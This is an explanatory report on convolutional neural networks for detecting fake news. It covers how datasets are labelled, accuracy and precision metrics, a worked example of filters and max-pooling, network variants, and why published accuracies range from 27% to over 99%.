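# Convolutional neural networks for fake news detection: accuracy, opacity to readers, and explanation

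## The task, the labels and the terms

Fake news is false or misleading content presented as news. Interest in detecting it automatically grew quickly after the 2016 US presidential election, and researchers have since built many detectors, which are programs that score how likely an article is to be fake. One common design is the convolutional neural network (CNN), which came from image recognition. For text, it slides small learned filters along the words of an article and keeps their strongest responses. It needs only the article's wording, not a database of facts, a record of who shared the article or the publisher's name. On several standard datasets, the network's label matches the dataset's label more than nine times in ten, but readers cannot see what produced the network's label.

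### What counts as fake news

Researchers have not agreed on one definition of fake news. In *Social Media and Fake News in the 2016 Election*, the economists Allcott and Gentzkow (2017) restrict the term to articles that are "intentionally and verifiably false" and could mislead readers. This definition excludes honest reporting mistakes and reports that are slanted but not false. It includes some satire, such as a July 2016 story on the site WTOE 5 News that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump. The site's "About" page described its content as fantasy, but the article did not, and people shared the story more than a million times.

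In *A Survey of Fake News*, Zhou and Zafarani (2018) give a narrow definition close to this one (intentionally false news from a news outlet) and a broad one that covers any false news, whatever the motive. They offer the broad definition partly because datasets usually record whether a claim is true but seldom record why somebody made it. In *The science of fake news*, Lazer, Baum and colleagues (2018) focus on the publisher and define fake news as copying the form of news reporting but not its editorial process or intent. They advise researchers who want to measure its prevalence to count publishers, not stories, so that they don't have to judge each story separately.

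These definitions involve three separate questions: whether a claim in the article is false, whether its source is unreliable, and whether the text is written like the texts of unreliable sources. The answers often agree, but they can differ. When Allcott and Gentzkow drew a random sample of articles from 65 fake news sites, they classed just under 55% as false, including some whose claims nobody had refuted but which other sites would surely have covered had they been true. A program that marked everything from those 65 sites as fake would therefore be wrong about the content of nearly half the articles, even though it was right about the sources.

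A false article can also have almost the same style as a true one. In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) took articles from The New York Times and added or deleted negations such as "not", which reversed the meaning of some statements but left the prose almost unchanged. They then trained Grover, a strong detector at the time, on examples of this manipulation. With two changed negations per article, Grover labelled 53% of the test articles correctly, little better than chance.

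A detector that uses only the text can therefore judge only style. It can identify false articles only to the extent that they read differently from true ones. Cao, Metzger and Zafarani (2026), in *Fake News Theories*, collect predictions from psychology and communication research that fake news should use more intense and more negative language, and fewer quotations and attributions, because its producers care more about attracting attention and persuading readers than informing them. But Zhou and Zafarani point out that several of the older theories came from forensic psychology and concerned deceptive testimony, not news. False articles can also be well written, and as Verma (2026) writes in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, "textual form underdetermines factual accuracy".

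Research datasets also differ in what their labels are based on. Zhou and Zafarani describe datasets that take their labels from fact-checking sites such as PolitiFact, which judge particular claims. Other datasets label articles by source. In the widely used collection that Verma examined, the fake articles are those from outlets that fact-checking organisations had flagged.

### Learning from labelled articles

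A CNN learns to detect fake news through supervised learning rather than from hand-written rules. Developers collect a training set of articles already labelled fake or real, and an algorithm adjusts the CNN until its outputs match those labels. Zhou and Zafarani represent each article as a list of numbers **f** and define the task as finding a function S that turns **f** into a predicted label, 0 for true and 1 for fake.

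A detector could do well on its training set by memorising it, so researchers hold back other labelled articles, the test set, and report results on those. In one of the best-known CNN studies, *The Language of Fake News* (2018), O'Brien, Latessa and colleagues tested their detector on 4,000 randomly chosen articles that were not used in training. Good results on such a test can't come from memorisation alone. But according to Verma, a user wants to know the probability that the detector's label will be wrong on the articles it is used to check. A test set from the same collection as the training set gives the probability of error on articles like those in the collection, which matches the probability in use only if the collection resembles the news outside it.

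The detector's raw output is a score, for example a probability of 0.83 that an article is fake. Somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which the article gets the label "fake". Once that choice exists, each decision falls into one of four cells. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector processes 1,000 articles, of which 100 are fake:

| | Labelled fake | Labelled real |
|---|---|---|
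| Fake article | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) |
| Real article | 90 (false positives) | 810 (true negatives) |

Accuracy is the share of all articles that are labeled correctly, here (80 + 810) / 1,000, or 89%. Precision is the share of "fake" labels that are correct, here 80 / 170, or 47%. Recall is the share of fake articles that the detector catches, here 80 / 100, or 80%. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is high only when both are high. Here it is 0.59. A false positive is a real article labeled "fake", and this example has 90 of them, more than the 80 fake articles caught.

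Accuracy alone would hide this. A program that labelled all 1,000 articles real would be 90% accurate but catch no fake ones. Precision also depends on the mix of articles. With 500 fake and 500 real articles and the same error rates, the detector's precision would rise from 47% to 89%. Research datasets tend to be closer to this even split. O'Brien and colleagues' cleaned collection, for example, held 7,401 fake and 8,999 real articles. Readers' actual traffic was closer to the original mix of 100 fake and 900 real. In the month around the 2016 election, Allcott and Gentzkow counted 159 million visits to the fake news sites in their study, against 3 billion to the leading news sites.

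A detector can have the same accuracy in two tests but make different kinds of errors. Schuster and colleagues tested their detector on articles with six changed negations and on articles with ten, and its accuracy was 65% both times. With six changes, precision and recall were nearly equal, at 0.66 and 0.65. With ten, precision was 0.73 and recall only 0.47, so the detector raised fewer false alarms but missed more than half of the altered articles.

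Raising the threshold generally increases precision and lowers recall, and a threshold that works well for one mix of fake and real articles may work badly for another. Verma trained a simple word-based classifier on some news subjects and tested it on others, and F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.81. When Verma restored the original proportion of fake to real articles in the test set, F1 rose to 0.94. Much of the drop came from the changed mix and a threshold that didn't suit it, although the classifier was also somewhat worse at telling fake articles from real ones.

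### From images to text

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It is made up of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, which in many networks replaces negative values with zero. Each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, and the last layer produces the score. The weights start out roughly random. During training, an algorithm compares the score with the correct label, calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many thousands of these steps, the network may classify well, although nobody has decided what any single weight should represent.

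Such a calculation needs numbers as input, so each word in an article is represented by an embedding, a list of numbers learned so that words people use in similar ways get similar lists. Kim (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, used embeddings of 300 numbers per word that other researchers had trained on 100 billion words of Google News. Words with opposite meanings can also have similar embeddings. In one set that Kim examined, the nearest neighbour of "bad" was "good", presumably because the two words fit into the same sentences. After Kim adjusted the embeddings by training the network to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, the nearest neighbour of "bad" became "terrible".

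Engineers first developed CNNs for computer vision, where a filter responds to a small local pattern, such as an edge, wherever it occurs in a picture. Text also has local patterns, called n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. In 2011 Collobert and colleagues applied a convolutional layer to sentences. *A Convolutional Neural Network for Modelling Sentences* (Kalchbrenner, Grefenstette and Blunsom, 2014) presented a more elaborate network that could relate words far apart. Kim's network, from the same year, was much simpler, with a single layer of filters that covered three, four or five words at a time. With little tuning, it beat the best earlier results on four of seven standard tasks.

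The plain version spread quickly. In *A Sensitivity Analysis of (and Practitioners' Guide to) Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and Wallace (2015) tested which of its settings mattered and gave advice on using it. Wang brought CNNs to fake news detection in 2017 and, according to the survey *Combating Fake News* (2019), found them more accurate than two older kinds of classifier. Most CNN detectors, including the one by O'Brien and colleagues, used Kim's design with minor changes. By the time of *Knowledge Enhanced Multi-modal Fake News Detection* (2021), "text-CNN" was a standard technique for treating fake news detection as ordinary text classification.

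Kim designed the network for tasks like those in the benchmarks, which were to decide whether a review was favourable, whether a sentence was subjective, or whether the answer to a question was a person or a place. The wording of a sentence is usually enough to decide such things. Whether a news report is true is a different sort of question, but researchers applied the network to it with hardly any changes.

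Transformers, which relate every word of a text to every other, have largely displaced CNNs for processing text. In *Building a framework for fake news detection in the health domain*, Martinez-Rico, Araujo and colleagues (2024) described transformers as ubiquitous. Like CNNs, they depend on labelled articles, and people find their verdicts at least as hard to follow.

### Detection by other evidence

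Besides an article's wording, a detector can use how the article spreads: who shares it, how quickly, and how those accounts are connected. False stories tend to travel faster and further than true ones, but this evidence exists only after people have begun to share the article, when some of the harm may already be done. *Fake News Early Detection* (2019) relies on content alone for that reason.

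Judging an article by its source takes little effort and works from the moment of publication. However, Allcott and Gentzkow note that fake news sites tend to be short-lived, so a list of them soon goes out of date and misses new ones. Martinez-Rico and colleagues also warn that source-based labels are unreliable for outlets of intermediate credibility.

Only checking a claim against evidence directly tests whether it is true. One version breaks a sentence into subject, predicate and object, such as (Donald Trump, profession, president), and looks for the same triple in a large database of facts. If the triple is missing, it is hard to tell whether the claim is false or the database is incomplete, since news is often about things nobody has recorded yet. Other systems search the web for relevant pages and compare them with the claim, so their results depend on the quality of the pages they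 retrieve.

Compared with these, a text-only detector has practical appeal because it can score any article, from any site, as soon as it appears. But a writer can evade it by imitating the style of legitimate news, which Martinez-Rico and colleagues regard as the main weakness of all methods that work from the article's text as a whole. O'Brien and colleagues suggested combining their detector with automated fact-checking.

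### The people who receive the verdict

In this report, an end user is anyone who sees or is affected by a verdict and did not build the detector. Examples are a reader who sees a warning above an article, a moderator who must decide whether to remove it, and the author whose work was labelled. Their interests differ, since a reader misses an article worth reading when there is a false positive, but the author may lose an audience and a reputation.

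These detectors all give a score without reasons. O'Brien told MIT News, in *Peering under the hood of fake-news detectors*, "you get an answer and don't know why you got that answer." Xavier Boix, a co-author, imagined a browser extension that would highlight suspicious wording as people read, but said more research was needed on how useful this would be to them. Cao and colleagues make a similar complaint about detectors in general. They argue that journalists, policymakers and fact-checkers have to justify their decisions and cannot do so with a label alone.

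So we need to explain why a network built to classify sentences by their wording scores so well on a task that seems to require knowledge of the facts. We also need to explain how people who must rely on its classifications, or live with them, are affected by being unable to see the reasons for them.

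## How a convolutional network classifies an article

A CNN turns an article into a score by following the steps of Kim's design. It looks up an embedding for each word, scores every short run of words with each of its filters, keeps each filter's highest score, and combines those scores into one number.

### From words to a probability

A program first splits the article into words and looks up each word's embedding, a list of d numbers. An article of n words becomes a table with n rows and d columns, called the embedding matrix. Developers usually give all articles the same length by cutting long ones and padding short ones with blanks. *Self Multi-Head Attention-based Convolutional Neural Networks for fake news detection* (Fang, Gao and colleagues, 2019) kept the first 1,200 words of each article because most articles in its collection were no longer than that.

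A filter that covers h words has h × d weights, one for each number in h consecutive rows of the matrix. It starts at the first word and moves down one word at a time. At each position, the network multiplies every weight by the number it lines up with and adds the products. This sum is an inner product, and it is large when the embeddings match the pattern of the weights. If **w** stands for the filter's weights, **u**ᵢ for the embeddings of the h words starting at word i, and b for a constant, the filter's score at that position is

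cᵢ = f(**w** · **u**ᵢ + b)

Here f is the fixed nonlinear function, usually the one that replaces negative values with zero. An article of n words contains n − h + 1 such n-grams, so each filter produces n − h + 1 scores. Max-pooling keeps only the highest:

p = max(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ₋ₕ₊₁)

A network with m filters therefore reduces any article to m numbers, whether the article has 200 words or 2,000. The output layer multiplies each of these numbers by a weight of its own and adds the results and another constant:

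s = v₁p₁ + v₂p₂ + … + vₘpₘ + a

A filter with a positive weight v raises the fake score, and a filter with a negative weight lowers it. Finally, the sigmoid function converts s, which can be any number, into a probability between 0 and 1:

P(fake) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5. Some networks compute a separate score for each class and convert the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. With two classes, this is the same as applying the sigmoid to the difference between the scores. A high output can mean either true or fake, depending on the convention. In *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection* (2026), it means that the article is probably true.

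### A worked example

In a simplified example, the text is "shocking truth officials said" and each word's embedding has two numbers: (2, 0) for "shocking", (1, 0) for "truth", (0, 1) for "officials" and (0, 2) for "said". The network has two filters, each covering two words. Filter A adds the first numbers of the two words, so its weights are 1, 0, 1, 0. Filter B adds the second numbers, so its weights are 0, 1, 0, 1.

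| Word pair | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| shocking truth | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| truth officials | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| officials said | 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Highest score | 3 | 3 |

Pooling gives a value of 3 for both filters, from "shocking truth" for A and from "officials said" for B. Suppose the output layer gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of −0.5. The fake score is then 1 × 3 − 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and the sigmoid gives 1 / (1 + e⁻¹·⁵), or 0.82. With a threshold of 0.5, the network labels the text fake.

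The calculation ignores the order of the highest-scoring word pairs and how often they occur. "Officials said shocking truth" contains the same two pairs, so the probability stays at 0.82. Repeating "shocking truth" ten times does not change it either, because pooling keeps only the highest score. If the writer deletes "officials said", filter B's score falls to 0, which raises the fake score to 3 and the probability to 0.95.

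During training, each text comes with its correct label. A common measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave that label, which is 0.20 here if the text is fake and 1.70 if it is real. If the text is real, the training algorithm lowers both output weights, because both filters have positive pooled scores. Filter A then adds less to the fake score, and filter B subtracts more from it. The algorithm also changes the weights inside the filters. At this step, the change to filter A depends on the embeddings of "shocking truth" but not on those of the other two pairs, because a slight change in those pairs' scores would not change the maximum.

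### Size and training

Kim's network had 300 numbers per embedding and 100 filters for each of three widths. With two classes and a softmax output, training has to set about 361,000 numbers outside the embedding layer:

| Part of the network | Calculation | Numbers to learn |
|---|---|---|
| 100 filters of 3 words | 100 × (3 × 300 + 1) | 90,100 |
| 100 filters of 4 words | 100 × (4 × 300 + 1) | 120,100 |
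| 100 filters of 5 words | 100 × (5 × 300 + 1) | 150,100 |
| Output layer | 2 × (300 + 1) | 602 |
| Total | | 360,902 |

The embeddings take up far more space. Kim's collection of film reviews contained 18,765 different words, and at 300 numbers per word, their embeddings contain 5.6 million numbers. The CNN in *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection* is smaller, with 128 numbers per embedding and 128 filters that each span five words. It processes 750 words or word-like units per article, so each filter has 746 positions, and the filters together compute about 95,000 scores per article.

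Zhang and Wallace advise trying between 100 and 600 filters per width. Above 600, accuracy often fell and otherwise rose very little, probably because the network began to fit peculiarities of the training set. To prevent this, Kim used dropout, which sets a random half of the pooled scores to zero at each training step so that the network can't depend on a particular combination of filters. Kim reported a relative improvement of 2% to 4% from dropout. Zhang and Wallace found much less benefit and suggested that a network with one layer of filters has too few weights to need it.

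Training also involves chance, because the starting weights, the order of the examples and the dropout are random. When Zhang and Wallace repeated an experiment 100 times with the same data and settings, average accuracy differed by up to 1.5 percentage points between the best and worst repetitions. Papers often claim that one design is better than another based on smaller differences.

### What the filters respond to

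In *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018) found that a common account of these networks is too simple. In that account, each filter detects one family of related phrases and max-pooling picks out the phrases that matter. The researchers tested it on small networks, with 50 numbers per embedding and filters of two to four words, which they trained to tell favourable from unfavourable reviews of films, electronic products and local businesses.

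Max-pooling always returns a score, even when the text has no phrase of the kind a filter responds to. In a favourable review with the words "nice looking and offers good protection", one filter associated with unfavourable reviews scored "looking and offers" highest. Jacovi and colleagues call such an n-gram accidental, and call it deliberate if it is selected with a high score. They supposed that each filter has a threshold and that scores below it don't affect the label.

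To find each filter's threshold, they assigned the filter to the class for which it had the largest output weight. They then ran the network on many reviews and recorded the filter's pooled score and the network's label for each. They set the threshold at the lowest score above which the label matched the filter's class at least 75% of the time. Setting all pooled scores below the thresholds to zero removed about 44% of the scores on the film reviews and slightly raised the network's accuracy. Results on the product reviews were similar. One filter lost 99.99% of its scores, so it had contributed almost nothing to the network's classifications.

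Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze (2020), in *Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets*, object that accidental n-grams still influence the decision. The objection is fair for single articles. Steady accuracy over a whole test set means that the low scores seldom decide a label, but they still enter the sum and can change the label of an article whose score is close to the cut-off. Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze also point out that the method works only if a single output layer follows the pooling. With more layers in between, no single weight connects a filter to a class.

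Jacovi and colleagues also split filters' scores for phrases into one part per word, which is possible because an inner product is a sum over words. One filter from the product-review network scored "'m really pleased" at 9.50, of which 2.59 came from "'m", 1.86 from "really" and 5.05 from "pleased". It scored "'m not pleased" at only 4.24, because "not" in the middle position contributed −3.40. The same filter gave "is extremely useful" 9.50 and "is not useful" 2.86. Filters thus suppress negated phrases as well as detecting favourable ones, as long as the negation falls within the few words the filter covers.

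A single filter can also respond to phrases that have little in common. Jacovi and colleagues took one filter from the business-review network and grouped its high-scoring phrases by how much each word contributed to the score. They found two clusters. The first contained 83% of the phrases, such as "am so grateful" and "also well worth", and most of the score came from the last word. The second contained "go wrong when" and "go wrong pairing", and most of the score came from the first two words. "Go wrong" counted as favourable because reviewers mostly used it in "can't go wrong" and "won't go wrong". A person who saw only the filter's highest-scoring phrases could easily miss the second cluster.

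Some filters had their highest possible scores for phrases that hardly occur in real text, so training had never corrected those scores. One filter gave "poorly designed junk" 7.31, its highest score for any phrase in the reviews, but it would have given "poorly displaying landfill" 10.28. Jacovi and colleagues note that someone could make the network misclassify a text by inserting a few such phrases, though they did not try it.

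These experiments used reviews, which are short and openly opinionated. The sentences in Kim's version of the film reviews averaged 20 words, so in a 1,000-word news article each filter takes its maximum over about fifty times as many n-grams. The share of accidental n-grams could well be different in news articles, but the mechanism is the same whatever the subject of the text.

### Why the design suits text classification

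Many classification tasks depend on telltale phrases that matter wherever they appear. *Deep Learning Based Text Classification* (2020), a review of the field, recommends CNNs for these tasks and recurrent networks, which process words one after another, for tasks that require understanding longer stretches of text. Max-pooling makes a phrase's position irrelevant by keeping only the highest score over the whole sentence. Zhang and Wallace tried replacing it with the maximum of each short segment, the 5 to 20 highest scores in their original order, and averages. Max-pooling gave better results than the other kinds of maximum on every dataset, and averaging did much worse on the two datasets where they tried it. They suggest that some n-grams predict the class better by themselves than the whole sentence does.

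The best region size and pooling method depend on the task. In *Effective Use of Word Order for Text Categorization with Convolutional Neural Networks*, Johnson and Zhang (2014) tuned these settings for two tasks. For classifying reviews as favourable or unfavourable, tuning selected regions of three words and max-pooling. For sorting Reuters news articles by topic, it selected regions of 20 words and averages over ten successive parts of the article. Johnson and Zhang presume that topics show in the wider context and that position matters because news articles put the most important sentences first. Fake news detectors mostly use short filters and max-pooling, as in review classification. This is a good choice if particular phrases distinguish fake articles, but a worse one if the signs are spread over the whole article.

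A filter also has the advantage of using the same weights at every position, so if it learns to respond to a phrase in headlines, it responds equally to that phrase in the last paragraph. A three-word filter with 300 numbers per embedding has 900 weights, while a network with separate weights for each of the 998 positions in a 1,000-word article would need 898,200 for the same job. That network would also have to learn the phrase separately at each position, from the few training articles in which the phrase appeared there.

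CNNs can also respond to phrases that never occurred in training. Older classifiers often treat each n-gram as a separate item, so learning about "very satisfied" does not help them score "entirely satisfied". A CNN computes a phrase's score from its words. In product reviews, Johnson and Zhang found that their network responded strongly to "is abysmally bad" and "am entirely satisfied", although neither these phrases nor the word pairs in them had appeared in the training reviews. For comparison, they trained a linear classifier on all single words, pairs and triples, and only four of its 100 most heavily weighted items were triples.

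Johnson and Zhang achieved this without embeddings from other sources. Pre-trained embeddings extend it to words that are rare in the labelled texts, because these words start with embeddings close to those of more common words used in similar ways. In Kim's tests on film reviews, accuracy was 76.1% when the embeddings started out random, 81.0% with fixed pre-trained embeddings, and 81.5% when training could adjust them. The gain was smaller for classifying questions, where the corresponding figures were 91.2%, 92.8% and 93.6%.

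CNNs train fairly fast, though only by the standards of neural networks. A graphics processor can compute thousands of filter scores at the same time because the scores don't depend on one another, while a recurrent network has to finish with one word before it can start on the next. Johnson and Zhang's networks took between a few minutes and a few hours to train on 2014 hardware, while a linear classifier took nine minutes on one core of an ordinary processor. Zhang and Wallace described CNN training as relatively slow. *An Enhanced MIBKA-CNN-BiLSTM Model for Fake Information Detection* credits CNNs and other single-model detectors with stable training and easy debugging.

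These advantages produced only modest gains over good linear classifiers. On film reviews, Zhang and Wallace measured 81.2% accuracy for the standard CNN and 79.7% for the best of three support vector machines, which were the usual linear or near-linear choice at the time. The CNN also led on questions, by 91.5% to 88.0%, but the support vector machine was 0.4 points ahead on short opinion phrases. *Does Neural Complexity Improve Health Misinformation Detection?* (2026) cites earlier research in which linear classifiers remained highly competitive with CNNs and recurrent networks at detecting fake news about COVID-19.

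### What the network cannot do

A five-word filter cannot respond to a relation between words six or more places apart. *SoPa* (2018) formalizes this limit: a one-layer CNN is equivalent to a collection of simple pattern-matching machines, each of which matches only spans of a fixed length. If a writer inserts another word into the pattern "what a great X", the span becomes longer, so the network has to learn the longer version separately or rely on a partial match.

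Pooling adds to the problem because it discards the positions of the highest-scoring phrases. If an article repeats a hoax in the first paragraph and refutes it in the last, some filters produce high scores for the wording of the hoax and others for the wording of the refutation, and the output layer adds them up. The calculation doesn't record that the refutation is about the hoax, so the score would be the same if the refutation used the same phrases about some other claim.

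For the same reason, the network cannot follow an argument. To judge whether evidence supports a conclusion, a reader has to keep track of who claims what and how their claims relate. The CNN classifies an article using only a few hundred maximum scores. If the article gives one death toll in the second paragraph and a different one in the ninth, no part of the network compares them.

A CNN also has no store of facts to check an article against. Its weights come from the labelled articles, and pre-trained embeddings add information about which words people use in similar ways, but not about events. *Does Neural Complexity Improve Health Misinformation Detection?* notes that CNNs, unlike networks with large-scale pre-training, do not bring in broad outside knowledge. A trained CNN also gives the same text the same score every time, so "the bridge is closed" gets the same score whether the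 bridge is still closed or has reopened.

### Variants

Most changes to the basic design are meant to let the network use more context. The simplest is to change the filter width. On film reviews, Zhang and Wallace obtained 77.9% accuracy with filters covering one word, 81.7% with seven and 80.9% with 30. Mixing several widths, as Kim did, helped on some datasets but not others. On film reviews, the best result was 81.7%, from 400 filters that all covered seven words, compared with 81.2% for Kim's mixture of three, four and five. That gap is within the range of chance variation. Zhang and Wallace also found that the best width may be larger for longer texts, so a width tuned on single sentences may not suit news articles.

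Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Text Classification Using CNN and Max-pooling*, took each maximum across phrases of two to six words instead of pooling each width separately. For long texts, they classified each sentence separately and averaged the results, giving more weight to sentences that scored high for some class. This raised accuracy on a collection of newsgroup posts from 83.4% to 85.6%. The average ignores sentence order, so the improvement did not come from following the text from one sentence to the next.

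A network can also stack several layers of filters. The second layer takes the first layer's scores as its input, so each of its filters depends on a longer stretch of text. If every filter covers h positions and there is no pooling between layers, L layers cover L × (h − 1) + 1 positions. Two layers of three-word filters cover five words, and 29 layers cover 59. Pooling between layers extends this reach. Kalchbrenner and colleagues used pooling that keeps several of the highest scores in their original order, and keeps more of them for longer sentences. Their network worked well on sentences, but when Johnson and Zhang trained it for 24 hours on full-length film reviews, its error rate was 10.1%, no better than that of a linear classifier with word pairs.

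Depth has helped mainly when the input is letters instead of words. *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (Zhang, Zhao and LeCun, 2015) showed that a CNN can classify text directly from its characters, and *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (Conneau, Schwenk and colleagues, 2016) found that accuracy kept rising with depth, up to 29 layers. Such a network has to build words out of letters before it can use phrases, which may be why it needs more layers. When the input is words, *Do Convolutional Networks need to be Deep for Text Classification?* (2017) found that a network with one wide layer of filters did better than deep ones, so Kim's shallow design remained a sensible choice for word-based detectors.

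Attention connects distant words more directly. Fang and colleagues put a self-attention layer between the embeddings and the filters. For each word, this layer compares the word's embedding with those of all other words in the article, turns the similarities into weights that add up to 1, and computes a weighted average of the embeddings across the whole text. The network attaches this average to the word's own embedding, so a three-word filter receives information about distant words as well as the three it covers. Accuracy rose by about two points on the data that O'Brien and colleagues had used for their plain CNN.

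Others combine the CNN with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that processes the text one word at a time, updating a set of stored numbers. In principle, these numbers can preserve information from the first word to the last, but in practice long articles cause difficulty. In Fang and colleagues' tests, a plain LSTM's F1 fell from 83% to 67% when the input was extended from the first 400 words of each article to the first 1,200.

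Merzah, Razmara and Salmanian (2026), in *Hybrid deep learning models for fake news detection*, ran a CNN branch and an LSTM branch side by side. The CNN branch had 128 filters for each width of two, three and four words, and the LSTM branch processed the text in both directions. Max-pooling reduced their combined output to 640 numbers. Removing the LSTM branch lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on a large English collection and by 7 points on a small Arabic one. Removing the CNN branch instead lowered it by 1.1 and 5 points. Each branch seems to improve accuracy, although part of the loss could come from making the network smaller.

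Even with the LSTM, the detector could not follow an argument. Among its errors, Merzah and colleagues found a fake article that it had labelled real, although the headline was "How Congress finally killed No Child Left Behind" and the text was about an election campaign. The detector also labelled as fake a true Arabic report that scorpions and mosquitoes were invading Arizona, but the label changed to real when the researchers replaced "invade" with a neutral verb meaning "spread". They concluded that the network relied on style more than on facts or on whether the headline fitted the text.

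In many recent hybrids, the CNN is only the last part of a larger network. BERT is a transformer already trained on large amounts of unlabelled text. The embedding it computes for a word depends on the surrounding words, so "bank" has different embeddings in sentences about rivers and loans. The detector in *Quantifying correlations between information overload and fake news during COVID-19 pandemic* (2026) passes BERT's embeddings through convolution, max-pooling and two more layers to classify texts as fake, true or unverified. Its developers first trained only the layers after BERT and then adjusted the whole network. *FakeStack* passes the output of a small BERT to a CNN and then to an LSTM. BERT's embeddings give even a short filter context from far outside the few words it covers, and BERT's earlier training supplies some general knowledge, but the detector still doesn't check any claim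 against a source. BERT also makes it harder to tell which words a filter has responded to, because the embeddings of the three or four words it covers depend on the rest of the passage.

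## How accurately convolutional networks detect fake news

Published accuracies for CNN detectors range from 27% to more than 99%. The datasets differ far more than the networks, which are much alike. On several datasets, a simple model that adds up word weights matches or outperforms a CNN.

### Early results, 2017 to 2020

*Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* (Wang, 2017) introduced LIAR, a dataset of 12,836 short statements about US politics from speeches, interviews, advertisements and social media. A PolitiFact editor had given each statement one of six grades, from "true" down to "pants on fire". Wang trained several classifiers on 10,269 statements, chose their settings with another 1,284 and tested them on the remaining 1,283. A program that gave every test statement the most common grade would have been right 20.8% of the time. The CNN was right 27.0% of the time, a support vector machine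 25.5%, logistic regression 24.7% and a bidirectional LSTM 23.3%.

The CNN classified about 19 more test statements correctly than the support vector machine. On the validation set, the CNN's accuracy was 26.0% and the support vector machine's was 25.8%. Wang also gave a hybrid network information about the speaker and the setting, such as party, job, home state and record of past ratings. With all of this information, the hybrid's test accuracy was 27.4%, or five more correct statements than the text-only CNN, but its validation accuracy was only 24.7%. With any single item, the hybrid was less accurate on the test set than the text-only CNN.

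In one of the statements, Donald Trump claimed that gross domestic product had been "below zero" in the last quarter and that this never happens. PolitiFact rated the claim "pants on fire" because growth had been negative 42 times in 68 years. A classifier that has only the wording lacks the growth figures needed to check the claim.

Researchers obtained much higher scores with whole articles. TI-CNN (2018), an early network, applied convolutional layers to both the text and the images of an article, then combined the resulting features with others defined by hand. Its results therefore don't show how well convolution over text works on its own.

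SMHA-CNN, the network with self-attention by Fang and colleagues, used text alone. They tested it on 12,228 fake and 9,762 real articles from the MIT collection that O'Brien and colleagues had used. The fake articles came from blacklisted websites, and the real ones from The Guardian and The New York Times. In five-fold cross-validation, where the network is tested on each fifth of the articles after training on the other four fifths, precision was 95.5% and recall 95.6%. The closest competitor was a gated recurrent unit network, a simpler relative of the LSTM. On the first 400 words of each article, its F1 was 92.6%, against 93.8% for SMHA-CNN. Fang and colleagues did not test a linear model.

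They also compared SMHA-CNN with a plain CNN, but took the plain CNN's accuracy of 93.5% from O'Brien and colleagues' paper instead of retraining it. SMHA-CNN was 95.9% accurate with embeddings trained on Google News, an improvement of 2.4 percentage points. With GloVe, another widely used set of embeddings, it was 94.7% accurate, so the choice of embeddings made about half as much difference as the whole improvement.

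*FNDNet* (2020) reported the highest accuracy of these early systems, 98.36%. Merzah and colleagues describe a network that passes GloVe embeddings to three parallel CNNs with filters of different widths, a design close to Kim's from six years earlier. According to *Fake News Detection* (2021), FNDNet was tested on the Fake News dataset from Kaggle, a website where people share datasets and compete to model them.

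### Why the scores range so widely

Two studies that each trained many models on the same data make the early results easier to interpret. *A Benchmark Study of Machine Learning Models for Online Fake News Detection* (2019) compares 19 models on three collections, using 80% of each for training and 20% for testing. *Does Neural Complexity Improve Health Misinformation Detection?* (October 2026) compares nine models on two collections of short texts about COVID-19, CONSTRAINT and COVID19-FNIR. The table combines their CNN results with those of Wang and of Fang and colleagues. The "largest class" column gives the approximate accuracy of a program that always gives the most common label.

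| Dataset | Typical text | Classes | Basis of the labels | Largest class | CNN accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIAR | 18-word statement | 6 | PolitiFact's rating of each statement | 21% | 27% |
| LIAR, grades merged | 18-word statement | 2 | PolitiFact's rating of each statement | 56% | 58% |
| Fake or Real News | 765-word article | 2 | Where the article came from | 50% | 86% |
| CONSTRAINT | Social media post | 2 | Fact-checking sites for fake, verified accounts for real | About half | 92% |
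| Combined Corpus | 644-word article | 2 | Where the article came from | 51% | 93% |
| MIT collection | Article, usually under 1,200 words | 2 | Where the article came from | 56% | 96% (with attention) |
| COVID19-FNIR | Short text on COVID-19 | 2 | Fact-checking sites for fake, news publishers for real | 52% | 99% |

The number of classes explains part of the range. A detector has more ways to be wrong with six grades than with two, and choosing "mostly true" when the right grade is "true" counts as an error. When the benchmark study merged LIAR's grades into two classes, with "half true" counted as real, the CNN's accuracy more than doubled. But the CNN was hardly more useful, since a program that called every statement real would have been right about 56% of the time.

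Longer texts also seem easier to classify, because they give the filters more phrases to respond to. In the benchmark study, a word-count classifier trained on 5,000 texts from each collection was more accurate on collections with a longer average text. However, the collections also differ in how their texts were labelled, and the COVID-19 texts are short but easy to classify. The study's best model was 98% accurate on Fake or Real News, even though it used at most the first 300 words or word pieces of articles that averaged 765 words.

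How the texts were labelled fits the pattern better. In LIAR, the same organisation rated true and false statements by the same kinds of speakers, so the statements differ in little besides whether they are true. In the other collections, fake and real texts came from different sources. *Towards Knowledge-Grounded Natural Language Understanding and Generation* (2024) describes a collection of 10,500 COVID-19 posts, with fake posts taken from fact-checking websites and real ones from verified Twitter accounts. A detector can label such posts correctly by telling official announcements from rumours. These comparisons are not controlled, since the collections also differ in subject and period, but no other difference in the table separates LIAR so clearly from the rest.

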